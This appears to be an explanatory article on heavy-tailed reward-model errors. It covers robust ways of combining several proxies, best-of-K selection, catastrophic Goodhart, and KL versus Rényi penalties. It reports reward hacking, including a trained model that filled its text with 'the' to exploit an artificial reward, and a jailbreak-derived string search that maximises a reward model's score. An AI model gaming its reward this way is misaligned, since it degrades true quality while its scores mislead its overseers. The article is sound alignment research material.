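# Heavy-tailed proxy errors and robust aggregators: the mean, median, trimmed mean, median-of-means and minimum

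## What is a proxy error, and when is its tail heavy?

A proxy is a score used in place of a true value that nobody can measure directly. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for understanding. Developers of language models use reward models, which learn from human judgments to score the outputs of another model. Every proxy is wrong to some degree, and choosing the output with the highest score tends to select outputs that the proxy overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking, or a Goodhart effect.

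A common precaution is to score each output with several proxies and combine the scores before choosing. In one example from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a reward model gave a positive score to an off-topic reply, and combining it with other reward models reduced the effect of the mistake. How well a way of combining scores works depends on the proxies' errors, mainly on how often very large ones occur.

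### Five proxies and three candidates

Suppose five proxies score three candidates, A, B and C. A candidate is any output, plan or policy that somebody might choose. The numbers below are invented, and proxy 5 is wildly wrong about A.

| | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 4 | 7 | 6 | B |
| Proxy 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 | B |
| Proxy 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | B |
| Proxy 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | C |
| Proxy 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 | B |
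| Proxy 5 | 60 | 6 | 6 | A |
| Mean | 15.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 | A |
| Median | 4 | 7 | 6 | B |
| Trimmed mean | 4.3 | 7 | 6 | B |
| Minimum | 3 | 2 | 5 | C |

The last four rows are aggregators, rules that turn the n proxy scores of one candidate into a single score. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by n. The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted. The trimmed mean is the average of the scores left after dropping the k highest and the k lowest, with k = 1 in the table. The minimum is the lowest score. A fifth aggregator, the median-of-means, divides the scores into equal groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages. It is not in the table because five scores don't divide into equal groups.

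A has the highest mean despite having the lowest true value. The other four proxies give A a total of 16, so any score above 15 from proxy 5 would have lifted A past B's total of 31. If those four scores had been lower, a larger error from proxy 5 could still have put A ahead. The minimum goes wrong because of an error in the opposite direction. Proxy 3 underrates B by 5 points, so C has the highest minimum. The median and the trimmed mean both favour B here, though they could disagree on other scores.

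### The error of an aggregate

A proxy error is the proxy's score for a candidate minus the candidate's true value. If the true value is V and the error of proxy j is X_j, then proxy j gives the candidate a score of V + X_j. In the table, proxy 5 has an error of +56 on A, and proxy 3 has an error of −5 on B. K is the number of candidates in the search.

All five aggregators share a property that statisticians call translation equivariance. Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the aggregate, because it leaves the order of the scores alone and raises every average by that amount. Since V is the same for all the proxies that score one candidate,

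aggregate(V + X_1, ..., V + X_n) = V + aggregate(X_1, ..., X_n).

Candidate A's errors are 0, +1, −1, 0 and +56, with a mean of 11.2, a median of 0 and a minimum of −1. Adding the true value of 4 gives 15.2, 4 and 3, which match the table.

A panel of proxies combined with one of these aggregators is equivalent to a single proxy whose error is the aggregate of the individual errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a single proxy equal to the true value plus an error, and its results apply to a panel once we know the tails of the aggregate error. Choosing an aggregator therefore means choosing an error distribution. A bias that is the same for every candidate shifts all the aggregates equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. Multiplying the scores together is not translation equivariant, so the product does not split into the true value plus an aggregate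 of the errors.

### A common scale and offset

The equation presupposes that all the proxies use the same unit and the same zero. Reward models often don't share a zero. Most of them learn from comparisons, in which a person reads two replies to a prompt and marks the better one. The usual statistical model for such data, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that reply 2 beats reply 1 as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of reply 2 minus that of reply 1. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change d, so the shifted model fits the data exactly as well as the original. Comparisons therefore determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that medians and minimums are "meaningless" if the models in a panel have different constants.

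Subtracting 10 from every score of proxy 1 in the table leaves that proxy's preferences unchanged. All three means fall by 2 and keep their order. But proxy 1 now supplies the minimum for every candidate (−6, −2 and −4), so the winner under the minimum changes from C to B. The trimmed means become 4, 5 and 5.7, so the winner under the trimmed mean changes from B to C. The medians of B and C tie at 6.

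Eisenstein and colleagues remove the freedom to shift all of a prompt's scores by a constant by adding a small penalty during training. The penalty is on the square of the summed scores of the two replies in each comparison, which pulls each pair's average score towards zero. Models that learn from ratings of single outputs, such as labels for factuality or toxicity, don't need this correction. Once a model is trained, one can instead subtract the proxy's median score for each prompt's candidates from their individual scores.

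The proxies' scores also need a common unit. Comparison data fix the unit, because a difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds of preference, but a judge that marks out of ten uses a different one. If the units differ, a proxy with a wide spread of scores will supply most of the minimums. Dividing each proxy's scores by the distance between their upper and lower quartiles is safer than dividing by their standard deviation, because one extreme error can inflate the standard deviation and squeeze all the proxy's other scores together.

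### Light tails, heavy tails and power laws

The upper tail of an error X is the probability P(X > x) of an overestimate larger than x, for large x. The lower tail is P(X < −x), the probability of an underestimate larger than x. The two can differ, as when people or programs can manipulate a proxy into giving scores that are far too high but hardly ever far too low. The error of such a proxy has a much heavier upper tail than lower tail.

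A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues use the formal definition that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every positive t. A light tail shrinks at an exponential rate or faster.

The heavy tails that matter most below are power laws, with

P(X > x) roughly equal to c · x^(−alpha)

for large x. The exponent alpha is the tail index, and a smaller alpha means a heavier tail. (The general definition lets c drift slowly with x, as a logarithm does.) Doubling x divides the probability by 2^alpha, no matter how large x already is. If alpha is 1.5, about 35 per cent of the errors above 10 are also above 20, and about 35 per cent of those above 1,000 are also above 2,000. With an exponential tail the corresponding share dwindles to nothing as x grows.

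The tail index also determines which moments exist. The moment of order p is the average of |X|^p, which equals the integral of p · x^(p−1) · P(|X| > x) over all positive x. Under a power law the integrand falls off like x^(p−1−alpha), so the integral is finite when p is below alpha and infinite otherwise. If alpha is above 2, the error has a mean and a finite variance. If alpha is above 1 but at most 2, the mean exists but the variance is infinite, and if alpha is 1 or below, there is no mean. When the two tails have different indices, the smaller index determines which moments exist.

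Four familiar distributions, in standard form, show how much tails vary in heaviness. The last two columns give the levels that a single draw exceeds with probability one in 10,000 and one in a million.

| Distribution | Upper tail for large x | Finite moments | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | e^(−x²/2) / (2.5x) | all | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Laplace | 0.5 · e^(−x) | all | 8.5 | 13.1 |
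| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.1 · x^(−3) | order below 3 | 22 | 103 |
| Cauchy | 0.32 · x^(−1) | order below 1 | 3,183 | 318,310 |

The Gaussian's tails are so light that, according to *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026), one can treat the distribution as essentially bounded. A million draws have only about a one in four chance of including a value more than five standard deviations above the mean. The Laplace distribution has an exponential tail, which is on the border between light and heavy but counts as light. A Student t distribution's tail index equals its degrees of freedom. The Cauchy distribution is the Student t with one degree of freedom, and its tails are so heavy that it has no mean, although it is symmetric and has a well-defined median.

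### Three meanings of "heavy-tailed"

Papers use "heavy-tailed" in conflicting ways. Aliakbarpour, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate*, list half a dozen definitions that are not equivalent. Three usages matter for proxies.

Some authors use "heavy-tailed" to mean infinite variance, which for a power law means alpha is 2 or below. Statisticians who study robust averages use the term more broadly. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) covers data known only to have finite variance, and also gives results for infinite variance. This broader usage includes a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has finite variance.

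Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study tails that can be heavier than exponential even though every moment is finite. They use the sub-Weibull family, in which P(|X| ≥ x) is at most 2 · exp(−(x/s)^theta) for some scale s. A theta of 2 gives tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, a theta of 1 gives tails no heavier than an exponential's, and a theta below 1 allows heavier ones. These are still far lighter than power-law tails. The expected largest of K errors grows at most like (log K)^(1/theta), whereas under a power law with alpha above 1 it grows like K^(1/alpha). Going from 10,000 candidates to a million multiplies (log K)^(1/theta) by 2.25 if theta is 0.5, and K^(1/alpha) by about 22 if alpha is 1.5.

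Zhang and colleagues use "sub-exponential" for a theta of 1, which is a light tail. In extreme value theory, however, "subexponential" names a class of heavy-tailed distributions that includes the power laws and the lognormal.

The remaining usage of "heavy-tailed" applies to scores with a ceiling. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) studies the choice among many language-model replies when all scores lie between 0 and 1, and calls the scores heavy-tailed when many replies score near the maximum. In its model, the probability that a score falls within u of the ceiling is about u^(1/kappa), so a larger kappa means a heavier tail. With kappa at 5, about 63 per cent of replies score above 0.9; with kappa at 0.2, about one in 100,000 does. This kind of heavy tail describes the scores and does not measure the size of the errors. If the true value also lies between 0 and 1, no error can exceed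 1, and the error in one proxy out of five can shift the mean by at most 0.2.

No real reward model has a heavy tail in the strict sense, because a model that accepts texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs and therefore a highest score. Kwa and colleagues instead count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers. From here on, "heavy-tailed" has that practical meaning, and calculations that need a definite tail use a power law with a stated alpha.

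### The standing example

To compare the aggregators on equal terms it helps to fix one set of errors. Take nine proxies, K = 10,000 candidates, and errors with

P(X > x) = P(X < −x) = 0.5 · x^(−1.5) for every x of at least 1.

One can simulate such an error by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, computing u^(−2/3), and flipping a coin for the sign. Half of the errors are smaller than 1.6 in size and one in ten is larger than 4.6, but one in a thousand is larger than 100. The tail index is 1.5 on both sides, so the mean exists and is zero by symmetry, but the variance is infinite. Because nine is odd, the median of nine scores is a single score, the fifth in order, and the scores also split into three groups of three for the median-of-means.

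The measure used here is the typical largest error, the level that the error exceeds on average once in K candidates. For a single proxy and K = 10,000, this level x satisfies 10,000 · 0.5 · x^(−1.5) = 1, so x = 5,000^(2/3), or about 292. The actual largest error varies a good deal from search to search. The chance that at least one candidate's error exceeds 292 is 63 per cent, and the chance that at least one exceeds 584 is 30 per cent. Gaussian errors with the same median size would have a typical largest error of 8.8, and an error twice that size would practically never occur.

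The example assumes that each error is independent of the true value and of the errors for other proxies and candidates. Kwa and colleagues concede that in real reward models, error seems to depend on true value. Independence between proxies is doubtful too. Besides the off-topic reply that a panel could catch, Eisenstein and colleagues show a long-winded reply that failed to answer the user but that every reward model in the panel rated positively.

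## What happens when the highest score is chosen and errors are heavy-tailed?

Best-of-K selection draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner's score is its true value plus its error, so the outcome depends on which of the two reaches more extreme values among K draws. A single proxy is enough to show this, and it can represent a whole panel.

### How fast the largest error grows

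Solving K · P(X > x) = 1, as in the standing example, gives a typical largest error of (cK)^(1/alpha) for an upper tail of c · x^(−alpha). A standard Gaussian's tail falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), which makes the solution close to the square root of 2 log K. (All logarithms here are natural.)

| K | Gaussian | Laplace | Standing example (alpha = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 13.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 8.5 | 292 |
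| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 13.1 | 6,300 |

For K = 10,000, the square root of 2 log K is 4.3, which is somewhat too high. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses the standard correction, which subtracts (log log K + log 4π) / (2√(2 log K)) and gives 3.7. The largest of 10,000 standard normal draws averages slightly higher, about 3.9, because it is sometimes well above its typical level.

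Suppose the true values in the standing example are standard normal. The best of the 10,000 candidates has a true value of about 3.9, while the largest error is about 292, so the candidate with the largest error nearly always has the highest score. Because errors are independent of true values, the winner's true value averages only about 0.008 (from a formula further down). If the errors were standard normal instead, true value would account for half of the winning score on average, and the winner's true value would average about 2.7.

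### What a very high score implies about true value

Kwa and colleagues analyse a closely related kind of selection. They accept any candidate whose score is at least t, and then let t grow. With t set at the level that one candidate in K exceeds, the accepted candidates resemble the winners of best-of-K selection. Their theorem for heavy-tailed errors is

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

In the limit, selecting for high scores does no better than picking at random, a result called catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem assumes that the true value V and the error X are independent, V has a finite mean, X is subexponential, and V has a much lighter upper tail than X.

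An error is subexponential, in the sense of extreme value theory, if the sum of two independent copies exceeds a large x about twice as often as a single copy does. This happens when large sums nearly always come from one very large error rather than two medium ones. The class includes power laws, the lognormal, and tails of the form e^(−x^a) with a between 0 and 1.

"Much lighter" means that t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to zero for some p above 1. If V also has a power-law tail, its tail index must be greater than alpha + 1. The extra 1 is necessary because a candidate that reaches the score t through its true value contributes a value of about t to the average. If the tail index of V lies between alpha and alpha + 1, most extreme scores still come from errors, but the few that come from true value involve values so large that the average true value of the accepted candidates grows without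 limit.

The proof starts from the formula for the conditional average,

E[V | X + V ≥ t] = ∫ v f(v) P(X > t − v) dv / ∫ f(v) P(X > t − v) dv,

where f is the density of V. Selection multiplies the density at each v by P(X > t − v), the probability that the error makes up the difference between v and t. Kwa and colleagues choose a function h(t) that grows to infinity, but much more slowly than t, and split the range of V into four regions:

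- V below −h(t). Such values are rare to begin with. Selection makes them rarer still, because the error would have to exceed t + h(t).
- V between −h(t) and h(t). A heavy tail is almost flat over such a short distance, so P(X > t − v) is nearly the same for every v in the region and V keeps its original distribution. In the standing example, with t = 10,000 and h(t) = 100, the probability differs from P(X > t) by at most 1.5 per cent.
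- V between h(t) and t − h(t). Here V and X must both be fairly large. For a subexponential error this is so much less likely than one huge error that the region adds nothing to the average in the limit, although V can be almost as large as t.
- V above t − h(t). The true value gets to t almost unaided, and the tail of V is too light for this to matter.

Almost every accepted candidate therefore has a true value within h(t) of zero, with the same distribution as before selection.

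The result reverses for errors with sufficiently light tails. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to zero, and V is independent of X with a finite mean and no upper bound, then E[V | X + V > t] grows without limit as t grows. For any level c, a candidate with true value V below c needs an error above t − c to score above t, whereas for a candidate with V above c + 1, any error above t − c − 1 is enough. The ratio of the first error's probability to the second's tends to zero as t grows, so almost no candidates scoring above t have a true value below c. Because this holds for every c, the average true value of those candidates eventually exceeds any bound.

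Gaussian errors satisfy this condition but Laplace errors don't, because the Laplace ratio P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) stays at a fixed number below 1. With standard normal true values and Laplace errors of scale 1, selection multiplies the density of V by e^v. This raises the average of V from 0 to 1, where it stays however high t goes.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-K selection for K from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials at each K. They gave the true value V a standard deviation of 2 and most of the errors a standard deviation of 1, so that V accounted for most of the variation in ordinary scores. With Gaussian errors, the winner's true value kept rising as K increased. They also paired three heavy-tailed error distributions (a lognormal and Student t distributions with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom) with two distributions of V. In five of these six combinations, the winner's true value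 rose at first, then began to fall at a K of roughly 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked at a much larger K. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail index is 0.5, selection produced no clear gain at any K.

### Why a KL penalty does not help

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalise it for moving away from the original model, hoping that it will keep producing outputs that the reward model scores accurately. The standard penalty is on the KL divergence, the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)) over the new model's outputs y, where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of y under the new and original models.

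Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail for any heavy-tailed score with a finite mean. Take a high level t and raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, keeping the relative probabilities of those outputs as they were. Scale the remaining outputs down to make room. The average score rises by at least about c, since a share c/t of the outputs now scores more than t. The KL divergence is at most about

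(c/t) · log(1 / P(score > t)).

For a heavy tail, log(1 / P(score > t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence tends to zero as t grows.

In the standing example, we set c = 10 and reweight outputs by their errors alone. With t = 1,000, errors above 1,000 occur in 1 per cent of outputs, up from about one in 63,000. The average error rises to about 30, at a KL divergence of 0.055. Raising t to 1,000,000 keeps the average error at about 30 but reduces the divergence to 0.00009. If the errors were standard normal, a divergence of 0.055 could raise the average by at most 0.33, and a divergence of 0.00009 by at most about 0.013.

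In the example, the true value V is independent of the error X, so reweighting by error leaves the average of V unchanged. More generally, if V is light-tailed, its average approaches the original model's as the KL divergence goes to zero, even if V and X are not independent. The result applies to language models because a model can produce any reweighting of whole texts by adjusting its probabilities for each successive word.

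The theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, which could still raise true value. They did produce the failure once on purpose, by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, with a reward model's score as the true value and an added artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Training adjusted the penalty to hold the KL divergence near a target of 0.5. The proxy reward still passed one billion, and the model's texts filled up with "the". They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

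With light-tailed errors, a KL penalty works much better. If the penalty is beta times the divergence, the best model multiplies the original probability of each output by e^((V+X)/beta), up to a constant. When V and X are independent, this factor splits into e^(V/beta) and e^(X/beta), so the optimization raises V exactly as if there were no error. As beta shrinks, the average of an unbounded V grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues state this result for all light-tailed errors, but it holds only for tails lighter than exponential. With Laplace errors of scale b, the average of e^(X/beta) is infinite when beta is b or less, so no best model exists.

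### Rényi divergence

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with the Rényi divergence. For an order r above 1, this is 1/(r − 1) times the logarithm of the average of (P(y)/Q(y))^r over the original model's outputs. Because the ratio is raised to a power, the divergence rises sharply when the probability of a rare output is multiplied by a large factor, as in the construction above. The best model also changes from one that weights outputs exponentially by score, under a KL penalty, to one that drops every output scoring below a threshold, under a Rényi limit. It weights the remaining outputs by a power of the amount by which their scores exceed the threshold. For order 2, the weight is proportional to that amount.

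For scores with sub-Weibull tails, Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit D on the Rényi divergence keeps the gain in the average score below

C · (2^(1/theta) · (D + a)^(1/theta) + 2),

where C is the scale of the scores, theta describes the tail as before, and a is a constant that depends on r and theta. A KL limit offers no such guarantee when theta is below 1.

Power laws are not sub-Weibull, but Hölder's inequality gives a corresponding condition for them. A Rényi limit of order r bounds the average error if the moment of order r/(r − 1) is finite, which for a power law requires alpha above r/(r − 1). If alpha is below that, the construction with c/t shows that the Rényi limit doesn't bound the average error either. In the standing example alpha is 1.5, so r must be greater than 3. At order 2 the average error can stay at 30 while the divergence falls to zero, although t must be far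 larger than for KL.

Best-of-K selection has a limited Rényi divergence of its own. Zhang and colleagues show, under an assumption about how outputs relate to their scores, that it is at most

(1/(r − 1)) · log(K^r / (r(K − 1) + 1)),

which is below log K. For K = 10,000 and order 2 it comes to 8.5. The average score of the winner can therefore rise by an amount of order (log K)^(1/theta) at most, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-K selection avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart effects when tails are sub-Weibull.

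But their bound is on the proxy score, which can rise modestly without any gain in true value. An error whose tail falls like e^(−x^theta) with theta below 1 is subexponential, so the theorem of Kwa and colleagues still applies. If true values have Gaussian tails, the winner's true value returns to the average as K grows, even though its score slowly rises.

### When true value has a ceiling

Many true values are bounded. For example, an answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses how best-of-K selection affects a bounded true value V when errors are independent of V.

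Suppose half of the candidates are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0), and the winner has a score of s. If it is right, its error is s − 1, and if it is wrong, its error is s. The probability that it is right depends on how much more likely an error of s − 1 is than an error of s:

| Errors | Winner is right if s = 10 | Winner is right if s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 99.99% | practically 100% |
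| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Standing example | 57% | 50.6% |

The general result depends on how steeply the logarithm of the error's density falls when the error x is large. For Gaussian errors with standard deviation sigma, the slope is x/sigma², which grows without limit. For Laplace errors of scale b, it is 1/b at every positive x. For a power law, it is about (alpha + 1)/x, which tends to zero, so at extreme scores an error one unit larger is almost as likely.

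| Errors | Winner's average true value as K grows | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | rises to the highest possible value | slowly; the gap often shrinks like 1/√(log K) |
| Laplace, scale b | levels off at E[V · e^(V/b)] / E[e^(V/b)] | quickly |
| Power law | returns to the average of all candidates | the excess shrinks like K^(−1/alpha) |

For a power law, the winner's average true value exceeds the overall average by approximately

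(alpha + 1) · Gamma(1 + 1/alpha) · Var(V) / (typical largest error),

where Gamma is the gamma function. With alpha at 1.5, a variance of 1 and a typical largest error of 292, this gives the 0.008 quoted earlier. (Normal true values have no ceiling, but their tails are so light that the approximation still holds.) A heavier tail brings the decline sooner because the largest error grows faster with K.

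If the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace errors, adding candidates never lowers the expected true value of the one chosen, whatever the distribution of V. Gui and colleagues also prove that for any other error density, there is some two-valued V for which a higher score can mean a lower expected true value.

### Simulations with up to 512 candidates

Gui and colleagues tested the theory in 162 simulated settings, covering every combination of three distributions of true value, six correlations between score and true value (from 0.5 to 0.95) and nine kinds of error. In each setting they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and tracked the true value of the highest-scoring candidate as K, the number of candidates compared, rose to 512. They counted a downturn only if the fall from the peak to K = 512 was statistically distinguishable from zero.

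The theory applies most directly to the 54 settings in which true value was uniform between −√3 and √3, a range that gives it a standard deviation of 1. Selection turned down in 24 of them, all with Student t errors:

| Student t errors | Downturn by K = 512? |
|---|---|
| 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom | yes, at all six correlations |
| 10 degrees of freedom | borderline |
| 30 degrees of freedom | no |

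Neither Gaussian nor Laplace errors produced a downturn. A Student t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom has a power-law tail, so the true value must eventually fall under it too, but only far beyond K = 512. At K = 512, the factor K^(−1/alpha) is still 0.81, compared with 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom. The distributions with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom all have finite variance, so finite variance doesn't prevent a downturn in best-of-K selection with a single proxy.

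A better proxy delayed the downturn and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from K = 12 to K = 32, and the fall after it shrank from 0.50 to 0.30. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak was at K = 128 and the fall was only 0.018.

The peak can come at a surprisingly small K. Gui and colleagues calculated the best K exactly for the case where half of the candidates are right. It was 5 for Student t errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changed these values.

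If the winner's average true value rises with K in tests at small K, that can't rule out a decline at much larger K. Suppose one candidate in a million has an error drawn from a power law and all the others have Gaussian errors. At K = 1,000, the power-law errors can change the winner's average true value by at most a thousandth of the range of V, which is too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. But as K grows, all the extreme scores eventually come from these rare errors, and the winner's average true value returns to the average across all candidates.

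### Errors whose size depends on true value

Light-tailed errors protect true value only if they don't depend on it in a harmful way. An unbiased proxy can fail even when its errors are Gaussian. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value V is standard normal and the proxy is exact unless V lies between −1 and 1, where it adds a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2. A very high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre candidate with a large error than from an exceptional one with no error, so the average true value of the accepted candidates stays bounded as the threshold t grows. The average approaches 1, the top of the noisy interval, because candidates with V near 1 need a smaller error to pass t, and smaller errors are more likely. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly give the limit as 0.

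Gui and colleagues prove a general version for bounded V. If the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation sigma(V), the winner's true value tends to the value of V at which sigma is largest, provided there is only one. The logarithm of the probability density of a score s is approximately

−s²/(2 · sigma(V)²) + s · V/sigma(V)².

For large s, the s² term dominates, and it depends on V only through sigma. So a slightly noisier group of candidates eventually wins as s grows, however low its true value.

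They simulated this in 12 further settings. When the noise was greatest for the best candidates, the winner's true value kept rising up to K = 512 at all six correlations. When the noise was greatest for the worst candidates, the winner's true value peaked and then fell at the four lower correlations, with peaks at K = 4, 6, 12 and 32. The largest fall was 1.94, which left the winner worse than a random pick, since true value could not exceed 1.73 and averaged 0. Ordinary measures of accuracy did little to reveal the problem. In one of the failing settings, the proxy still ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

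Yano and colleagues give a formula for when the trouble starts if answers are simply right or wrong. Let the scores of correct answers be Gaussian with mean m_c and standard deviation s_c, and those of wrong answers Gaussian with mean m_w and standard deviation s_w. Suppose correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The highest scores in the two groups are roughly m_c + s_c · √(2 log K) and m_w + s_w · √(2 log K), and they are equal when

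K = exp((m_c − m_w)² / (2(s_w − s_c)²)).

Below this K, the correct answers' higher mean usually determines which answer wins. Well above it, the wrong answers' larger spread does, and the share of correct winners falls towards zero. The crossover is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the means differ by 1 and s_c is 1, the crossover is at K = 7 when s_w is 1.5, at about 260 when s_w is 1.3, and at about 270,000 when s_w is 1.2. The formula ignores the proportion of candidates that are correct, and it gives the K at which the two maxima cross, which is not exactly the best K.

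Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in the scores that six reward models gave to answers in mathematics and programming, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. They turned the formula into a stopping rule that does not require knowing which answers are correct. The rule fits two Gaussians to the scores so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops once K passes the estimated crossover, though never before K = 32. With the reward model for which large searches most often reduced accuracy, stopping early improved accuracy on the problems where more candidates did harm, but not on the others. The rule can fail if the wrong answers to a problem have the higher average score.

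## Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Direct measurements suggest that reward models have light-tailed errors, but only a few models have been measured. In the clearest failures found in real candidate pools, the errors depended on true value. This dependence can make best-of-K selection fail even when tails are light.

### Plots and the Hill estimator

A quantile plot shows the sorted data against the values a reference distribution would typically produce. The points lie on a straight line if the data have the same shape as the reference distribution, and the right-hand end curves upwards if their upper tail is heavier. A log-survival plot shows the logarithm of the share of the data above x against x. An exponential tail of scale b gives a straight line with slope −1/b.

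The Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill introduced in 1975, turns the largest values into an estimate of the tail index. Sort the data so that X_(1) is the largest value, X_(2) the next and so on, and choose a number m of top values to use. The estimate is

H = (1/m) · [log(X_(1)/X_(m+1)) + ... + log(X_(m)/X_(m+1))].

H estimates 1/alpha. Under a power law, the share of the values above u that also exceed x is (x/u)^(−alpha), so log(X/u) for the values above u is exponentially distributed with mean 1/alpha. H is the sample mean of those logarithms.

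Suppose the six largest errors in a sample are 400, 180, 150, 110, 100 and 80, and m is 5. Dividing the first five by 80 and taking logarithms gives 1.61, 0.81, 0.63, 0.32 and 0.22. Their average, H, is 0.72, so the estimate of alpha is 1/0.72, or 1.4. This is close to the 1.5 in the standing example, but five values are too few for a precise estimate. The standard error of H is about H/√m, which is 0.32 here, and the range within two standard errors of H corresponds to values of alpha from 0.7 to 13. With m = 100, the standard error would be a tenth of H.

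A larger m reduces the noise but includes values from the body of the distribution, where the power law may not hold. Analysts therefore plot H for many values of m and look for a range where H stays roughly constant.

| | Gaussian | Laplace | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile plot against an exponential | bends down | straight | bends up ever more steeply |
| Log-survival plot | falls ever more steeply | straight | flattens out |
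| Log-survival plot with x on a log scale | falls ever more steeply | falls ever more steeply | straight, with slope −alpha |
| Hill estimate from ever more extreme values | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 | settles at 1/alpha |

H falls towards 0 slowly. For a standard exponential distribution, H averages about 0.18 when computed from the top 1 per cent of the data, which looks like a power law with an alpha between 5 and 6. Even the top 0.01 per cent gives about 0.10.

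H also depends on where zero is placed on the scale. Adding 100 to all six errors in the example lowers H to 0.41 and raises the estimate of alpha to 2.4, which would mean a finite variance. The effect fades for values that are extreme enough, but it matters in ordinary samples of reward-model scores because comparison data don't determine where zero is.

No sample can rule out a heavier tail beyond its own range. If one output in 100,000 has a huge error, a sample of 30,000 outputs has a 74 per cent chance of containing none. Finding none in a sample of that size shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of huge errors is below about one in 10,000, so a search through a million candidates could still include about a hundred.

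### The first measurements, in 2024

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models that had done reasonably well on the benchmark RewardBench. These were an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens from the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

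| Reward model | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | random tokens | approximately normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | text from Llama 7B-chat | approximately normal, with a longer lower tail |
| Starling 7B-alpha | random tokens | heavier than normal; ambiguous beyond that |

For Starling on Llama's text, the exponential quantile plot bent downwards and the Hill plot never levelled off, both signs of a light tail. On random tokens, one outlier in the exponential quantile plot suggested a heavy tail. The Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated over the rest. If 0.20 is taken as an estimate of 1/alpha, the tail index is 5, which would give a finite variance and a typical largest error that grows only like K^0.2. But an exponential distribution produces similar values at this sample size, so the Hill plot isn't enough to distinguish a heavy tail from an exponential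 one. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result for Llama's text, since nobody would start from a model that outputs random tokens.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring text directly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding strings that make chat models ignore their safety training. They ran it for 1,000 iterations on 133-token strings to maximize Starling's score. The best string scored 2.24, while Llama's ordinary output averaged −0.33. Llama would produce that string with a probability of about e^(−1340).

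A heavy tail would allow a model to gain a lot of reward at a small KL divergence by producing such strings occasionally. If a model outputs a string of original probability q with a new, much larger probability p, and otherwise behaves as before, its KL divergence from the original is about p · log(p/q). With p at 1 per cent, this comes to

0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats,

where a nat is the unit of divergence for natural logarithms. The average reward rises by 0.01 · (2.2377 + 0.3329), or about 0.026. (Kwa and colleagues print both sums with a wrong sign, but their totals are right.) The same 13.35 nats would pay for keeping only the top one in 630,000 of the original model's outputs. If scores are normal, that raises the average by nearly five standard deviations.

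Making a string this improbable more likely would raise the average reward by 1 at a divergence of 0.1 nats only if the string scored about 13,000 points above average. The one the search found scores 2.6 points above average. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings, and that a stronger search might find much higher scores.

### From scores to errors

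These measurements are of scores rather than the errors that the theory concerns. Kwa and colleagues say that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it, because a heavy-tailed error could cancel a heavy-tailed true value. For example, a proxy that ignores rare, extremely valuable outputs has a light-tailed score and a heavy lower tail of errors. They consider such cancellation unusual.

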